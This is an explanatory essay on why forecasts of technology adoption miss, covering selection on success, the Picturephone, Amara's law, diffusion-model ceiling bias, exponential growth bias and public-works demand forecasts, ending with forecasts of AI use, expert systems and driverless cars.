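Selection on success can make forecasters look timid when someone collects old forecasts only for technologies that are now widely used. Suppose fifty technologies each reached 50 million users after forecasts of 10 million, while the forecasts for fifty others were five times too high. Someone who looked only at the first fifty would find every forecast too low and wrongly conclude that forecasters tend to underestimate.

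A list of underestimated successes, however long, can't show which way forecasts lean in general, because the successes would look the same even if most of the technologies had failed. If 100 technologies are each forecast to reach 10 million, and 80 reach 2 million while 20 reach 50 million, the average natural log of actual over forecast adoption is about -0.97. The forecasts were therefore too high by a factor of 2.6 on geometric average, yet the 20 successes alone would show a fivefold underestimate. A list of famous flops can't show the general lean either, because it would contain only overestimates.

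A forecast of 10 million may also have been sensible. Someone who thought 2 million and 50 million equally likely might well choose 10 million, which would be wrong by a factor of five either way. But an investor with a stake in all 100 technologies would have wanted a higher figure. In the original example, the technologies end up with 2.6 billion users in total, counting a person once for each technology, against a forecast of 1 billion, because each success beats its forecast by 40 million users and each failure falls short by only 8 million. So forecasts can be far too low in total even when they are too high and too low by the same factor equally often.

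People often generalise from successful technologies without noticing it. *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks*, in strategy+business, concludes that experts "massively underestimate" new technologies. It cites the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts, which did lag actual growth for 15 years, but solar power is one of the energy technologies that took off.

### Forecasts of growth markets

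In 1986 Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, and Conrad Berenson reviewed about 90 forecasts of growth markets from the American business press of the 1960s and 1970s, and judged that roughly half had failed. Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes* drew on a wider collection. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, its sources included a 1966 study by the technology company TRW, articles in *Newsweek* and *Business Week*, and numerous corporate studies. Schnaars judged that only about 20% of the predictions had come true. Woudhuysen's *Back to the future again* gives Schnaars's estimate as less than a quarter of predicted growth markets.

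Schnaars mostly asked whether the predicted market had appeared, so his results don't include forecast ratios to average, but some of his cases have numbers. In 1968 companies used about 4,000 fax machines for business letters, and one executive predicted that sales would reach 500,000 within a few years. The machines were expensive and very slow. Even in 1987, after a long delay and a sudden boom, sales were only about 300,000.

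But his 20% figure describes published forecasts, which, as with early computers, were probably more enthusiastic than the ones companies made for their own planning.

Many of the forecasts that *Megamistakes* listed as failures came true after the book appeared. *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes* (Naik, 2014) points out that people now have video calls, and computers combined with telephones, in roughly the form forecasters had described. Naik concludes that many of these forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. He adds that an error of two decades hardly matters to someone describing the distant future, but would ruin a company deciding whether to invest.

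Short-term forecasts for existing industries did better. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* examined the magazine's yearly outlooks from 1978 on and found that 80% correctly predicted an industry's general direction over the coming year. That is much easier than predicting whether a new market will appear.

Schnaars found growth forecasts "grossly optimistic" except in computing, where even boastful predictions had usually come true. His later study with Carvalho confirmed this for the period after 1950. He thought the computer market kept expanding because costs fell and performance rose for decades.

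### The Picturephone

Forecasts for AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen, were among the largest overestimates of the period. AT&T showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964. The chemical company Union Carbide tested it and liked it because employees made fewer trips between offices and kept to the subject in meetings.

*Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from Schnaars's book, includes a forecast from the late 1960s that 100,000 Picturephones would be in use by 1975. In 1969 the Institute for the Future told AT&T that Americans would have 3 million of them by 1985, with revenue of $5 billion. If that was a yearly figure, it came to about $140 a month per phone. AT&T charged about $160 a month when it opened the service in Pittsburgh in 1970, so the Institute seems to have assumed that millions of people would pay nearly that much.

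AT&T's Picturephone service had about 450 customers at its peak in early 1973. If each had one phone, the forecast for 1975 was too high by a factor of more than 200. That is a bigger miss than the famous forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers, which was too low by a factor of about 120. By the early 1980s AT&T had turned the Picturephone into a service for special meeting rooms, and the number in use in 1985 was a tiny fraction of the 3 million forecast.

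Schnaars thought that high prices only partly explained why people did not take up video calls at first. Callers already had the ordinary telephone, which was good enough for most conversations, and they preferred to hold important meetings in person. People took up video calls decades later, when they could make them cheaply on computers and phones they had bought for other purposes.

### Predicted inventions and their dates

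In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The share was about 80% in computers and communication, and 50% or less in each of the eight other fields. The experts gave high marks to widespread business use of computers and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

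Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they might have meant something weaker. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept odds of up to five to one in favour, a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 were more likely than that. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

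Albright's scores can show only whether the forecasts were too optimistic, because Kahn and Wiener expected each innovation by 2000. One that arrived in 1975 scored as a success, just like one that arrived in 1999. The forecast about business computers was correct, but it gave no number that could have been too low. The economist John Kay, looking back at the book, thought that someone extending historical rates of change from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, except in electronics, where they would have expected too little.

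In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 succeeded if the event came between 2014 and 2026. The sample was 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). About 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about dates, while experts were better at choosing events that eventually happened.

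*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), led by one of the same four co-authors, applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Of these, 128 were about technology and the rest about subjects such as population, energy and the economy. About 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. Across all subjects, forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as those for ten years ahead, partly because the rule allows three years' error on a ten-year forecast and nine years' on a 30-year one.

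Mullins also found that events came early about as often as late. But a timing error can only be measured for an event that has happened, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis had come true at any date. The comparison therefore left out the other 187, which is selection on success again. If all 187 and half of the 236 were too optimistic, that would be about 72% of the sample. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 187 predicted things unrelated to progress, such as continued population patterns.

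The analysis included 58 forecasts by expert panels, nearly all from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By 2018, 19 of them had come true, on average about six years earlier than the experts had predicted, and 39 had not. Anyone who looked only at the 19 would conclude that experts in 1964 were too pessimistic about technology.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found forecasts to be much more accurate. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies that gather or process information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles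 and other physical systems averaged 0.65.

However, their test was easier to pass. A forecast counted as entirely true if any country had a fully tested prototype, offered the system for sale or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies may not buy many units of a weapon until they need it. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. An invention can pass their test even if almost nobody uses it, so a score of 0.76 is little help in judging adoption forecasts.

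| Study | Sample | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnaars, 1989 | Hundreds of published predictions, many about growth markets | Predicted market or product appeared | about 20% |
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Panel judged that it had materialised | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Happened within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
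| Mullins | 128 long-range technology forecasts | Same rule as Fye and colleagues | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | Working system existed somewhere | 76% (average score) |

The shares also depend on how difficult the forecasts were. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* argues that we can learn little from studies like these, because the original forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and nobody knows how well a simple rule would have done on the same questions. Many forecasts were also vague. A 1964 prediction of a central data store with "wide access" came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

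Choosing forecasters before checking their predictions is another way to avoid picking cases with hindsight. Luu, a programmer and blogger, checked old predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and thought their record was quite bad. His review disputed a more favourable one on Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Futurists become well known partly by making bold predictions, so they may be more optimistic than the planners at a telephone company.

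### Technologies nobody forecast

Kott and Perconti warn that their study, like most others, does not count technologies that nobody predicted. Two studies did look for these. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. The editors expected each to have a profound effect on the economy soon. Funk found market sizes for 33 of them, mostly for 2015. Only four had sales above $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million.

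Funk then searched the business press for technologies that had sales above $10 billion by 2015 but had never been on the magazine's lists. He found eight, including smartphones at $400 billion, cloud computing at $175 billion and tablets at $60 billion. The editors expected too much of most of the technologies they picked and overlooked some much larger ones. Funk chose the eight because they had succeeded and did not try to list every success the editors missed, so we can't use the eight to calculate how often the editors missed one. The sales figures come from market research firms, which define terms such as "big data" loosely.

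Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, revisited predictions that expert panels made in 2001 about breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next 20 years. In 2017, a new panel judged that 15 of the 17 predictions were close or had the direction right. But three breakthroughs had occurred that the first panels had not predicted, and a score based only on the 17 predictions would miss them.

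### Amara's law

Another common claim, known as Amara's law, is that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future in the 1970s and 1980s, but the idea is older. In his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a modern maxim that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten.

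The law doesn't define the short run or the long run in years, and "effects" could mean users, revenue or social change, so it can't be tested as stated. One testable version would be that forecast ratios are below 1 at short horizons and above 1 at long ones. For dates, this would mean that events forecast for the next few years happen later than forecast, and events forecast for the distant future happen earlier.

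Mullins compared timing errors in forecasts made 10 to 36 years ahead and found no trend with how far ahead they looked. Fye and colleagues also included shorter-range forecasts and found no overall bias towards early or late dates. These results are only weak evidence against the law, because they cover the dates of events that happened, not the size of their effects.

Individual forecasts don't follow a consistent pattern either. For American mobile phones, a 1984 forecast for 1990 was too low by a factor of 3.5 or more, and another for 2000 was too low by a factor of about 50. The law predicts the long-run error but not the short-run one. Forrester's five-year forecasts of online shopping were too high, as the law predicts for the short run. Twenty-year forecasts of electricity use made around 1970 were also too high, although the law predicts that long-run forecasts will be too low.

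A forecaster who draws a straight line where adoption follows an S-curve will overestimate adoption at first and underestimate it later, as in Amara's law. In the earlier example, the S-curve has a ceiling of 80%, early growth of 40% a year and a midpoint in year 10. A straight-line forecast of 4 percentage points a year from zero is right for year 10, at 40%. But it gives 20% for year 5, when actual adoption is 13%, and 60% for year 15, when actual adoption is 67%. A forecaster who instead extends the early growth of 40% a year will be nearly right at first and then much too high, predicting 77% for year 10.

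Amara's law also assumes that the technology succeeds. Forecasters overestimated adoption of the Picturephone for 1975 and even more for 1985. Human hibernation has had no long-run effects, so forecasters could not have underestimated them. People remember the law when a disappointing technology recovers, as the internet did after 2000, and rarely apply it to technologies that never recover.

### What if the technology is general-purpose?

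Inventions that stayed small are not called general-purpose, so the class contains only successes. Even so, forecasters may really have underestimated these technologies. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees that forecasts are usually too optimistic, but lists railways, cars, computers and mobile phones as technologies that spread more widely than people expected. These are among the most important technologies of the past two centuries, and anyone forecasting another technology of this kind would want to adjust for the underestimation.

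A forecaster does not know at the start whether a technology will be one that people underestimate. In 1969 a Bell Laboratories magazine article compared the potential benefits of the Picturephone with those of the telephone. If its readers had raised their forecasts on the assumption that people always underestimate such inventions, they would have made a very large error even larger.

In the earlier example of 100 technologies, the rough correction to a forecast depends on p, the probability that the technology will be one of the successes. The average log of the forecast ratio is (2p - 1) × 1.61, where 1.61 is the log of 5. A forecast needs no correction if p is 0.5. It would be multiplied by about 2.2 if p is 0.75, by about 3.6 if p is 0.9, and by the full 5 only if success is certain.

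Even that calculation assumes that the original forecast left out the possibility of extraordinary success. If people already believe that a technology will transform the economy, they have probably raised their forecasts to match, and raising them again counts the same belief twice. By 1999 almost everyone in business believed this about the internet, and Forrester's forecast of online shopping for 2004 was about twice the actual figure.

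There may be early signs, though, that a technology belongs to the class. Albright thought that sustained falls in cost and gains in capability were already visible in computing and communications in 1967, and explained why those forecasts did so well. He recommended looking for such trends today, because lower costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements, which keeps the trend going. Schnaars also credited the steady direction of change in computing. Another sign, Naik suggests, is that many different industries stand to gain. Everyone from banks to airlines had a reason to want better computers, whereas hardly anyone outside AT&T cared whether the Picturephone succeeded.

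These signs would have helped in at least one comparison, between nuclear power and computing. In the 1960s many people expected nuclear power to become cheap and spread widely, and Kahn and Wiener's list included several uses of nuclear explosives. By the mid-1970s, a forecaster could have seen that the cost of computing had kept falling while the cost of reactors had not.

Falling costs alone do not identify a general-purpose technology, however. Farmer and Lafond's cost study of 53 technologies includes many ordinary chemicals that became steadily cheaper but never transformed the economy. The evidence that the signs work also comes mostly from computing and communications, which Albright, Schnaars and Naik all examined in hindsight. Nobody seems to have applied the signs to many technologies early on and then counted how many of the ones that showed them became general-purpose.

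## Why do adoption forecasts miss?

Some causes of error make adoption forecasts too low, others make them too high, and a few do either, depending on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. Forecasts come out too low partly because it is hard to tell from early data where adoption will level off, and fitted curves tend to put the ceiling too low. People also underestimate compound growth and leave out the customers that cheaper products and new uses will bring in. Forecasts come out too high because buyers take years to change how they work, and because many forecasts come from people who need a large number to raise money.

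### Ceilings estimated from early data

Suppose the number of subscribers to a new service follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 million, a growth rate of 0.4 and a midpoint in year 15. In year 10, an analyst fits a curve to the counts for years 5 to 10. A curve with a ceiling of 50 million, a growth rate of 0.425 and a midpoint of 12.7 stays within about 4% of the true curve in all six years. A curve with a ceiling of 200 million, a growth rate of 0.389 and a midpoint of 17.1 stays within 2%.

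| Year | Ceiling 50 million | Ceiling 100 million (true) | Ceiling 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 15 | 36 | 50 | 61 |
| 20 | 48 | 88 | 151 |

When adoption is far below its ceiling, growth is almost exponential, and the ceiling slows it only slightly. In year 10 the number of subscribers grows by 43% on the true curve, 40% on the low one and 45% on the high one. Real counts are rarely accurate enough to distinguish these rates. For example, estimates of the number of web users in mid-1996 differed by a factor of almost five.

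Nothing in this example makes the analyst more likely to choose 50 million than 200 million. The evidence that fitted ceilings lean low comes mainly from tests of the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 and which market researchers still use widely. It assumes that some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others copy earlier adopters. New adopters in a year are:

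(p + q × N/K) × (K - N)

N is the number of people who have adopted so far and K is the ceiling, so K - N is the number who have yet to adopt. Of those remaining, p is the share who would adopt in a year without imitating others, and q measures how strongly they imitate others. With K at 100 million, p at 0.01 and q at 0.4, about 1 million people adopt in the first year. Once half have adopted, the rate is 0.21 × 50 million, or 10.5 million a year, and at 90 million it has fallen to 3.7 million. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve, with r equal to q. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys later versions of the model, including ones that add prices, successive product generations and random shocks.

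Users of the Bass model had noticed that its estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the time of the estimate. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) investigated why. Across twelve innovations, each 10% rise in the number of adopters observed raised the estimated ceiling by roughly 5%. At that rate, doubling the number of adopters would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40%.

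They then generated artificial data from the Bass model, so the model was correct by construction. The fitted ceiling could still be 20% too low and the imitation coefficient 30% too high, because a short, noisy series contains too little information to estimate three parameters reliably. The bias was worse with fewer data points, more noise, or more adoption still to come. Adding parameters to make the model more realistic made the estimates shift even more as new data arrived.

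The bias isn't universal. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* examined simulated data and 12 real adoption series, and found that the way estimates drift depends on the shape of the adoption curve. When a product has a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model assumes, the estimated ceiling on adoption starts too high and falls as more data come in.

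If a forecast's ceiling is 20% too low, actual adoption will eventually be 1.25 times the forecast. That explains only a small part of misses like those for mobile phones in 2000. Those forecasters had hardly any data to fit a curve to and worked from their idea of who would want a car phone. Modis's 2005 curves for internet use outside the rich countries are a better example of a ceiling that was too low.

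### Compound growth

In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, report that in some versions of the task 90% of people gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Showing people a graph of the series didn't help, nor did asking them to forecast each year in turn.

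Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe people as correctly continuing the series by a constant multiple, but using only about a fifth of the true exponent. For the pollution index, that means growth of about 22% a year instead of 172%, which gives an answer of about 400. When shown graphs, people used only about 4% of the exponent.

Few products grow by 172% a year for long. *Intuition and exponential growth* tested rates closer to those of real products, by asking how many people would have an infectious disease after 30 days if just under 1,000 had it now. At 9% growth a day, the median answer was 5,000 and the correct figure was about 13,000. At 26%, they were 15,000 and about a million. The forecast ratios are 2.6 and 67. Other participants were given the same growth as doubling times of eight and three days. Their median answers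 were 15,000 and 256,000, for ratios of 0.9 and 3.9. So the bias depends heavily on how growth is stated, and it is much larger when growth is faster.

Other changes in presentation also matter:

- Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed students the same rise as three, five or seven numbers. Those who saw three gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, apparently because the jumps between numbers looked bigger. An analyst with monthly figures might therefore be more cautious than one with yearly figures.
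- In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extrapolated from graphs. Their answers were near the correct value when the graph had a logarithmic scale, and far too low when it had an ordinary one.
- Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and asked for a forecast 15 days ahead. People who worked it out in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than people who answered straight away.

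Training reduces people's tendency to underestimate growth but does not remove it. Teichman and Zamir cite a study in which advanced economics and business students still underestimated growth, though by less than other students did. They also cite several studies in which calculators or cash prizes made no difference.

They also note a criticism of the 1975 experiment, that pollution need not grow exponentially, so people could reasonably have expected its growth to slow. This objection is stronger for adoption, which always slows in the end. In the earlier example of a service with a ceiling of 100 million, a forecaster in year 10 who draws a straight line through the last three years predicts 43 million subscribers for year 20. One who correctly compounds the latest growth rate of 43% predicts about 436 million. The actual figure is 88 million, about twice the first forecast and a fifth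 of the second.

Professionals make both mistakes. Compucon's projections for American mobile networks and the newspaper forecast of internet use in five developing countries both assumed roughly constant yearly additions. Utilities and fibre companies kept compounding a growth rate for years after it had stopped being accurate. Underestimating compound growth probably explains some of the low forecasts made before the midpoint of an S-curve. After the midpoint, assuming constant additions makes forecasts too high, because actual additions are shrinking.

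### Prices, complements and new uses

A forecaster who expects prices to stay the same will leave out everyone who would buy only at a lower price. Suppose each doubling of a product's total output cuts its price by 20%, and its price elasticity, the percentage rise in sales from a 1% price cut, is 1.5. After three doublings the price has roughly halved, yearly sales are 2.7 times what they would have been at the old price, and revenue is 40% higher. If the elasticity is only 0.5, sales rise by 40% but revenue falls by 28%. A forecaster who missed the price cut would underestimate the number of buyers in both cases, but would overestimate revenue in the second.

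Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that a model which ignores prices and other economic conditions is likely to start with too low a ceiling on adoption and raise it as data come in. Forecasters often expect prices to fall, but not far enough, as happened with mobile phones. When prices don't fall as expected, as with nuclear reactors, the forecast is too high instead.

Complementary products, which buyers need or want alongside the technology, can also make forecasts too low or too high. Nobody in 1975 could have allowed for the spreadsheet, which helped to sell office computers. But forecasts of a computer in every home depended on online shops and banks, forecasts for 3G depended on phones with usable screens, and none of these were ready. If a use depends on three products, each with an independent 50% chance of being ready within five years, the chance that all three will be ready by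 then is one in eight. A forecaster who judges each product separately may find each one likely enough and still be far too optimistic about all three being ready.

Leaving out a use that nobody has imagined can only make a forecast too low. IBM's low estimate for the 650, for example, left out payroll and billing. Forecasts can also be too high because they include uses that fail, as video calls on the Picturephone did. The known examples of unforeseen uses come from technologies that succeeded, so it is hard to say how much a forecaster should add for them.

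### Slow buyers and old assumptions

Firms can usually buy a technology faster than they can reorganise work around it. Suppose the number of adopters grows 40% a year and each firm takes four years to use the technology fully. Today's full users are then the firms that had adopted four years ago, or about a quarter (1/1.4⁴) of today's adopters. Someone who multiplies today's adopters by what a full user spends will overestimate revenue by a factor of almost four. If the number of adopters grows only 5% a year, about 82% of them are full users, and the same calculation overestimates revenue by only about 22%.

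This delay mainly affects forecasts of how heavily a technology is used, such as traffic and revenue, and it is largest when adoption is growing fastest. The record for computers and the internet fits this pattern. Office automation in the 1960s and online shopping in the early 2000s both fell short of forecasts, while the numbers of computers and internet users kept growing quickly.

Forecasters can also be slow to change their assumptions. Ascher's assumption drag, which kept the utilities' forecasts too high, can make forecasts too low as well. Road traffic in Denmark fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and Danish planners assumed in their models that the fall would last. Traffic grew rapidly again in the 1980s, and in the second half of the decade it exceeded their forecasts by 55%, compared with 3% about ten years earlier (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005, *How (In)accurate Are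 Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects*).

### Forecasts made to raise money

Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast demand with actual traffic for 210 road and rail projects in 14 countries. Their study is mainly about a different cause of missed forecasts, the pressure on people who want a project built. Public works are useful evidence because planners must forecast demand before construction, and someone counts the traffic afterwards whether or not the project succeeds.

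In one study, new railways carried on average 49% of the passengers forecast for their first year, or 61% if two German lines left out as outliers are included. Road traffic was about 10% above forecast on average, and large overestimates and underestimates were about equally common. Neither rail nor road forecasts improved over 30 years. The study suggests that rail promoters inflate demand because they compete harder for public money. Among the explanations it collected from project managers and researchers, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common for railways but was not among the main ones for roads.

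Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, reports that he tested technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for forecast errors and that the political ones fit best. He adds that forecasts for public works are similar to those in the share offerings of internet companies. *Survival of the Unfittest* rejects honest optimism as the main cause, partly because forecasters do not mention it. That omission is weak evidence, since optimistic people seldom notice that they are optimistic.

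Forecasts can also run high without anyone slanting them. Suppose ten cities each plan a railway that will carry 10 million passengers. Honest forecasters are off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, predicting 15 million passengers for five of the railways and 6.7 million for the other five. If the government funds only the five with the highest forecasts, every railway it builds will carry two-thirds of the passengers predicted. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) acknowledge in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* that their data may contain this bias. Collecting forecasts only for approved projects makes forecasts look too high, which is the opposite of the bias from collecting them only for technologies that succeeded.

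Their sample is larger, at 2,062 projects, though most have data only on costs. Benefits, usually measured by use in the first year, averaged 94% of forecast overall, but only 66% for railways and 42% for bus rapid transit, which gives buses their own lanes. Forecasts for roads, bridges and power plants were fairly accurate on average. Measuring only the first year counts a slow start as a shortfall, even if passengers come later. A few projects did far better than forecast, including a light-rail line near Karlsruhe in Germany, which had benefits 2.6 times the forecast.

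New technologies have plenty of promoters of this kind, such as Iridium's backers and the head of Level 3, but nobody has measured how often they inflate their numbers. Incentives can also make forecasts too low. Corporate planners who will have to explain unsold computers have reason to be cautious, as IBM's planners were. A company that wants to justify high prices has reason to say that few customers would buy at lower ones. The size of this error depends less on the technology than on who made the forecast and what they would lose by being wrong.

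### Which methods did best

*Technological forecasting* (Meade and Islam, 1998) lists 29 formulas that researchers had proposed for S-curves, sorted by when growth peaks. The choice of formula makes a large difference to the forecast ceiling. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling under the logistic curve, but at about 37% of it under the Gompertz curve, another common formula. If yearly additions peak when 20 million people have adopted, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 40 million and the Gompertz curve one of 54 million.

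*Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) is one of the broadest comparisons of forecasting methods, using 25 data series on technologies that were being replaced by newer ones. Of four standard models, the Bass and logistic were consistently more accurate than the Gompertz and log-logistic. Averaging the paths of the 25 technologies, adjusted to a common scale, gave forecasts about as accurate as those of the best two models. A panel of 250 British managers with forecasting experience, who forecast 12 of the series, also did about as well. Managers who saw the data in a table did better than those who saw a graph, and better than every model. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three data points matched or beat all the other methods.

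These results may not apply to new technologies. A declining product has a known starting level and cannot fall below zero, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess the ceiling. People also extrapolate declines much better than rises. When Timmers and Wagenaar used falling series, the median student took account of more than half the exponent, compared with a fifth for rising series. The best quarter of students were about right on the falling series.

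The best forecasting method depends heavily on the horizon. For the service with a ceiling of 100 million subscribers, a straight line through years 8 to 10 gives 15 million for year 11, when the actual figure is 17 million. The actual figure is 1.13 times the forecast in year 11 and 2.1 times the forecast in year 20. Simple methods were also nearly as good as complex ones for the western American utilities.

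Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on how similar past projects turned out. Their example is a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Its members had relied on their own plans, when the record of other teams would have been a much better guide. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that suitable past cases are harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and in 2005 they knew of no one who had used the method in practice to forecast travel demand.

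The horizons in the table are rough judgements from the cases in this section and the earlier ones.

| Cause | Direction of the error | Horizon at which it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling fitted to early data | Usually too low | Five years or more, from a forecast made well before the midpoint |
| Underestimating compound growth | Too low before the midpoint, too high after it | Three to ten years, when growth is fast |
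| Compounding a growth rate that has ended | Too high | Five years or more |
| Prices falling further than expected | Too low for users, either way for revenue | Five to fifteen years |
| Complementary products not ready | Too high | Two to ten years |
| Complementary products nobody foresaw | Too low | Ten years or more |
| Unforeseen uses | Too low | Ten years or more |
| Slow reorganisation by buyers | Too high for traffic, revenue and depth of use | The first five to ten years |
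| Old assumptions | Same direction as the outdated trend | The decade after the trend changes |
| Promoters raising money | Too high | The first years after launch |
| Funding only the projects with the highest forecasts | Too high | Any |

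## How have forecasts of AI use and revenue done so far?

American firms have predicted their own use of AI six months ahead fairly well since 2023, usually to within a couple of percentage points. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low, by a factor of 1.9 for the end of 2025 and apparently by less for the end of 2026. These forecasts were made a year ahead at most, for products that people were already buying. Two older sets of forecasts, for expert systems and driverless cars, were made further ahead and were much too high.

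### Expert systems and driverless cars

In the 1980s, many large companies built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules and apply them to new cases. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included the right parts, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont had about 100 in use and 500 in development. American sales of AI hardware and software were roughly $425 million in 1986, and market researchers commonly forecast that annual sales would reach several billion dollars within a few years.

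In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the specialized computers developers used to write many of these programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same job for less. Symbolics, the best-known maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. The market forecasts are hard to score exactly because companies did most of the work in-house and analysts disagreed about how much of it to count.

Grandon Gill, a management researcher, traced commercial expert systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that only about a third were still in active use by 1992. The main reasons were that users had not accepted the systems, the people who maintained them had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than technical or financial failures. Hall observed that adopters of most technologies seldom stop using them, but a forecaster who assumed this about expert systems would have overestimated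 their use by a factor of about three.

Forecasters did worse with driverless cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year, and when it opened a small service in Texas in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, but in 2021 they provided almost none. Even Waymo, Google's sister company and the most successful firm in the field, fell far behind its plans. In 2018 it arranged to buy up to 82,000 cars, but it had about 600 in 2020 and about 2,500 in late 2025.

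Business Insider's research arm also forecast in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. The forecast included cars that could steer, brake and accelerate with a driver still in charge. Carmakers sold millions of those, so by that definition it may have been roughly right. If only cars that need no driver count, it was too high by a factor of thousands.

A car that handles 99% of situations is useful to a driver who takes over for the rest, but it can't work as a robotaxi. Forecasters saw rapid progress on ordinary driving and expected cars to handle the rare situations soon after. Today's chatbots and coding tools are more like driver assistance, because a person can check the output and correct it. That is probably one reason they spread within months of going on sale, while robotaxis took years to reach a few cities.

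### Firms' forecasts of their own use

The best record of short-term AI forecasts comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the Bureau samples about 1.2 million American businesses with employees and divides them into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm is surveyed about once every 12 weeks. About 16% of the firms were responding when *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) described the first results.

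Since September 2023 the Bureau has asked firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they think they will be using it during the next six months. The share that answers yes to the second question is in effect a forecast by the people who will decide. Anyone can compare it with the share that reports using AI six months later.

This forecast can be wrong even when every firm judges its own chances correctly, because a firm can answer only yes, no or "do not know". Suppose that out of 100 firms, 15 are sure they will use AI and another 30 each think there is a 20% chance. Fifteen firms will answer yes, but about 21 will end up using AI, so the forecast will be too low. If instead many firms say yes to plans that have only a 70% chance of going ahead, the forecast will be too high.

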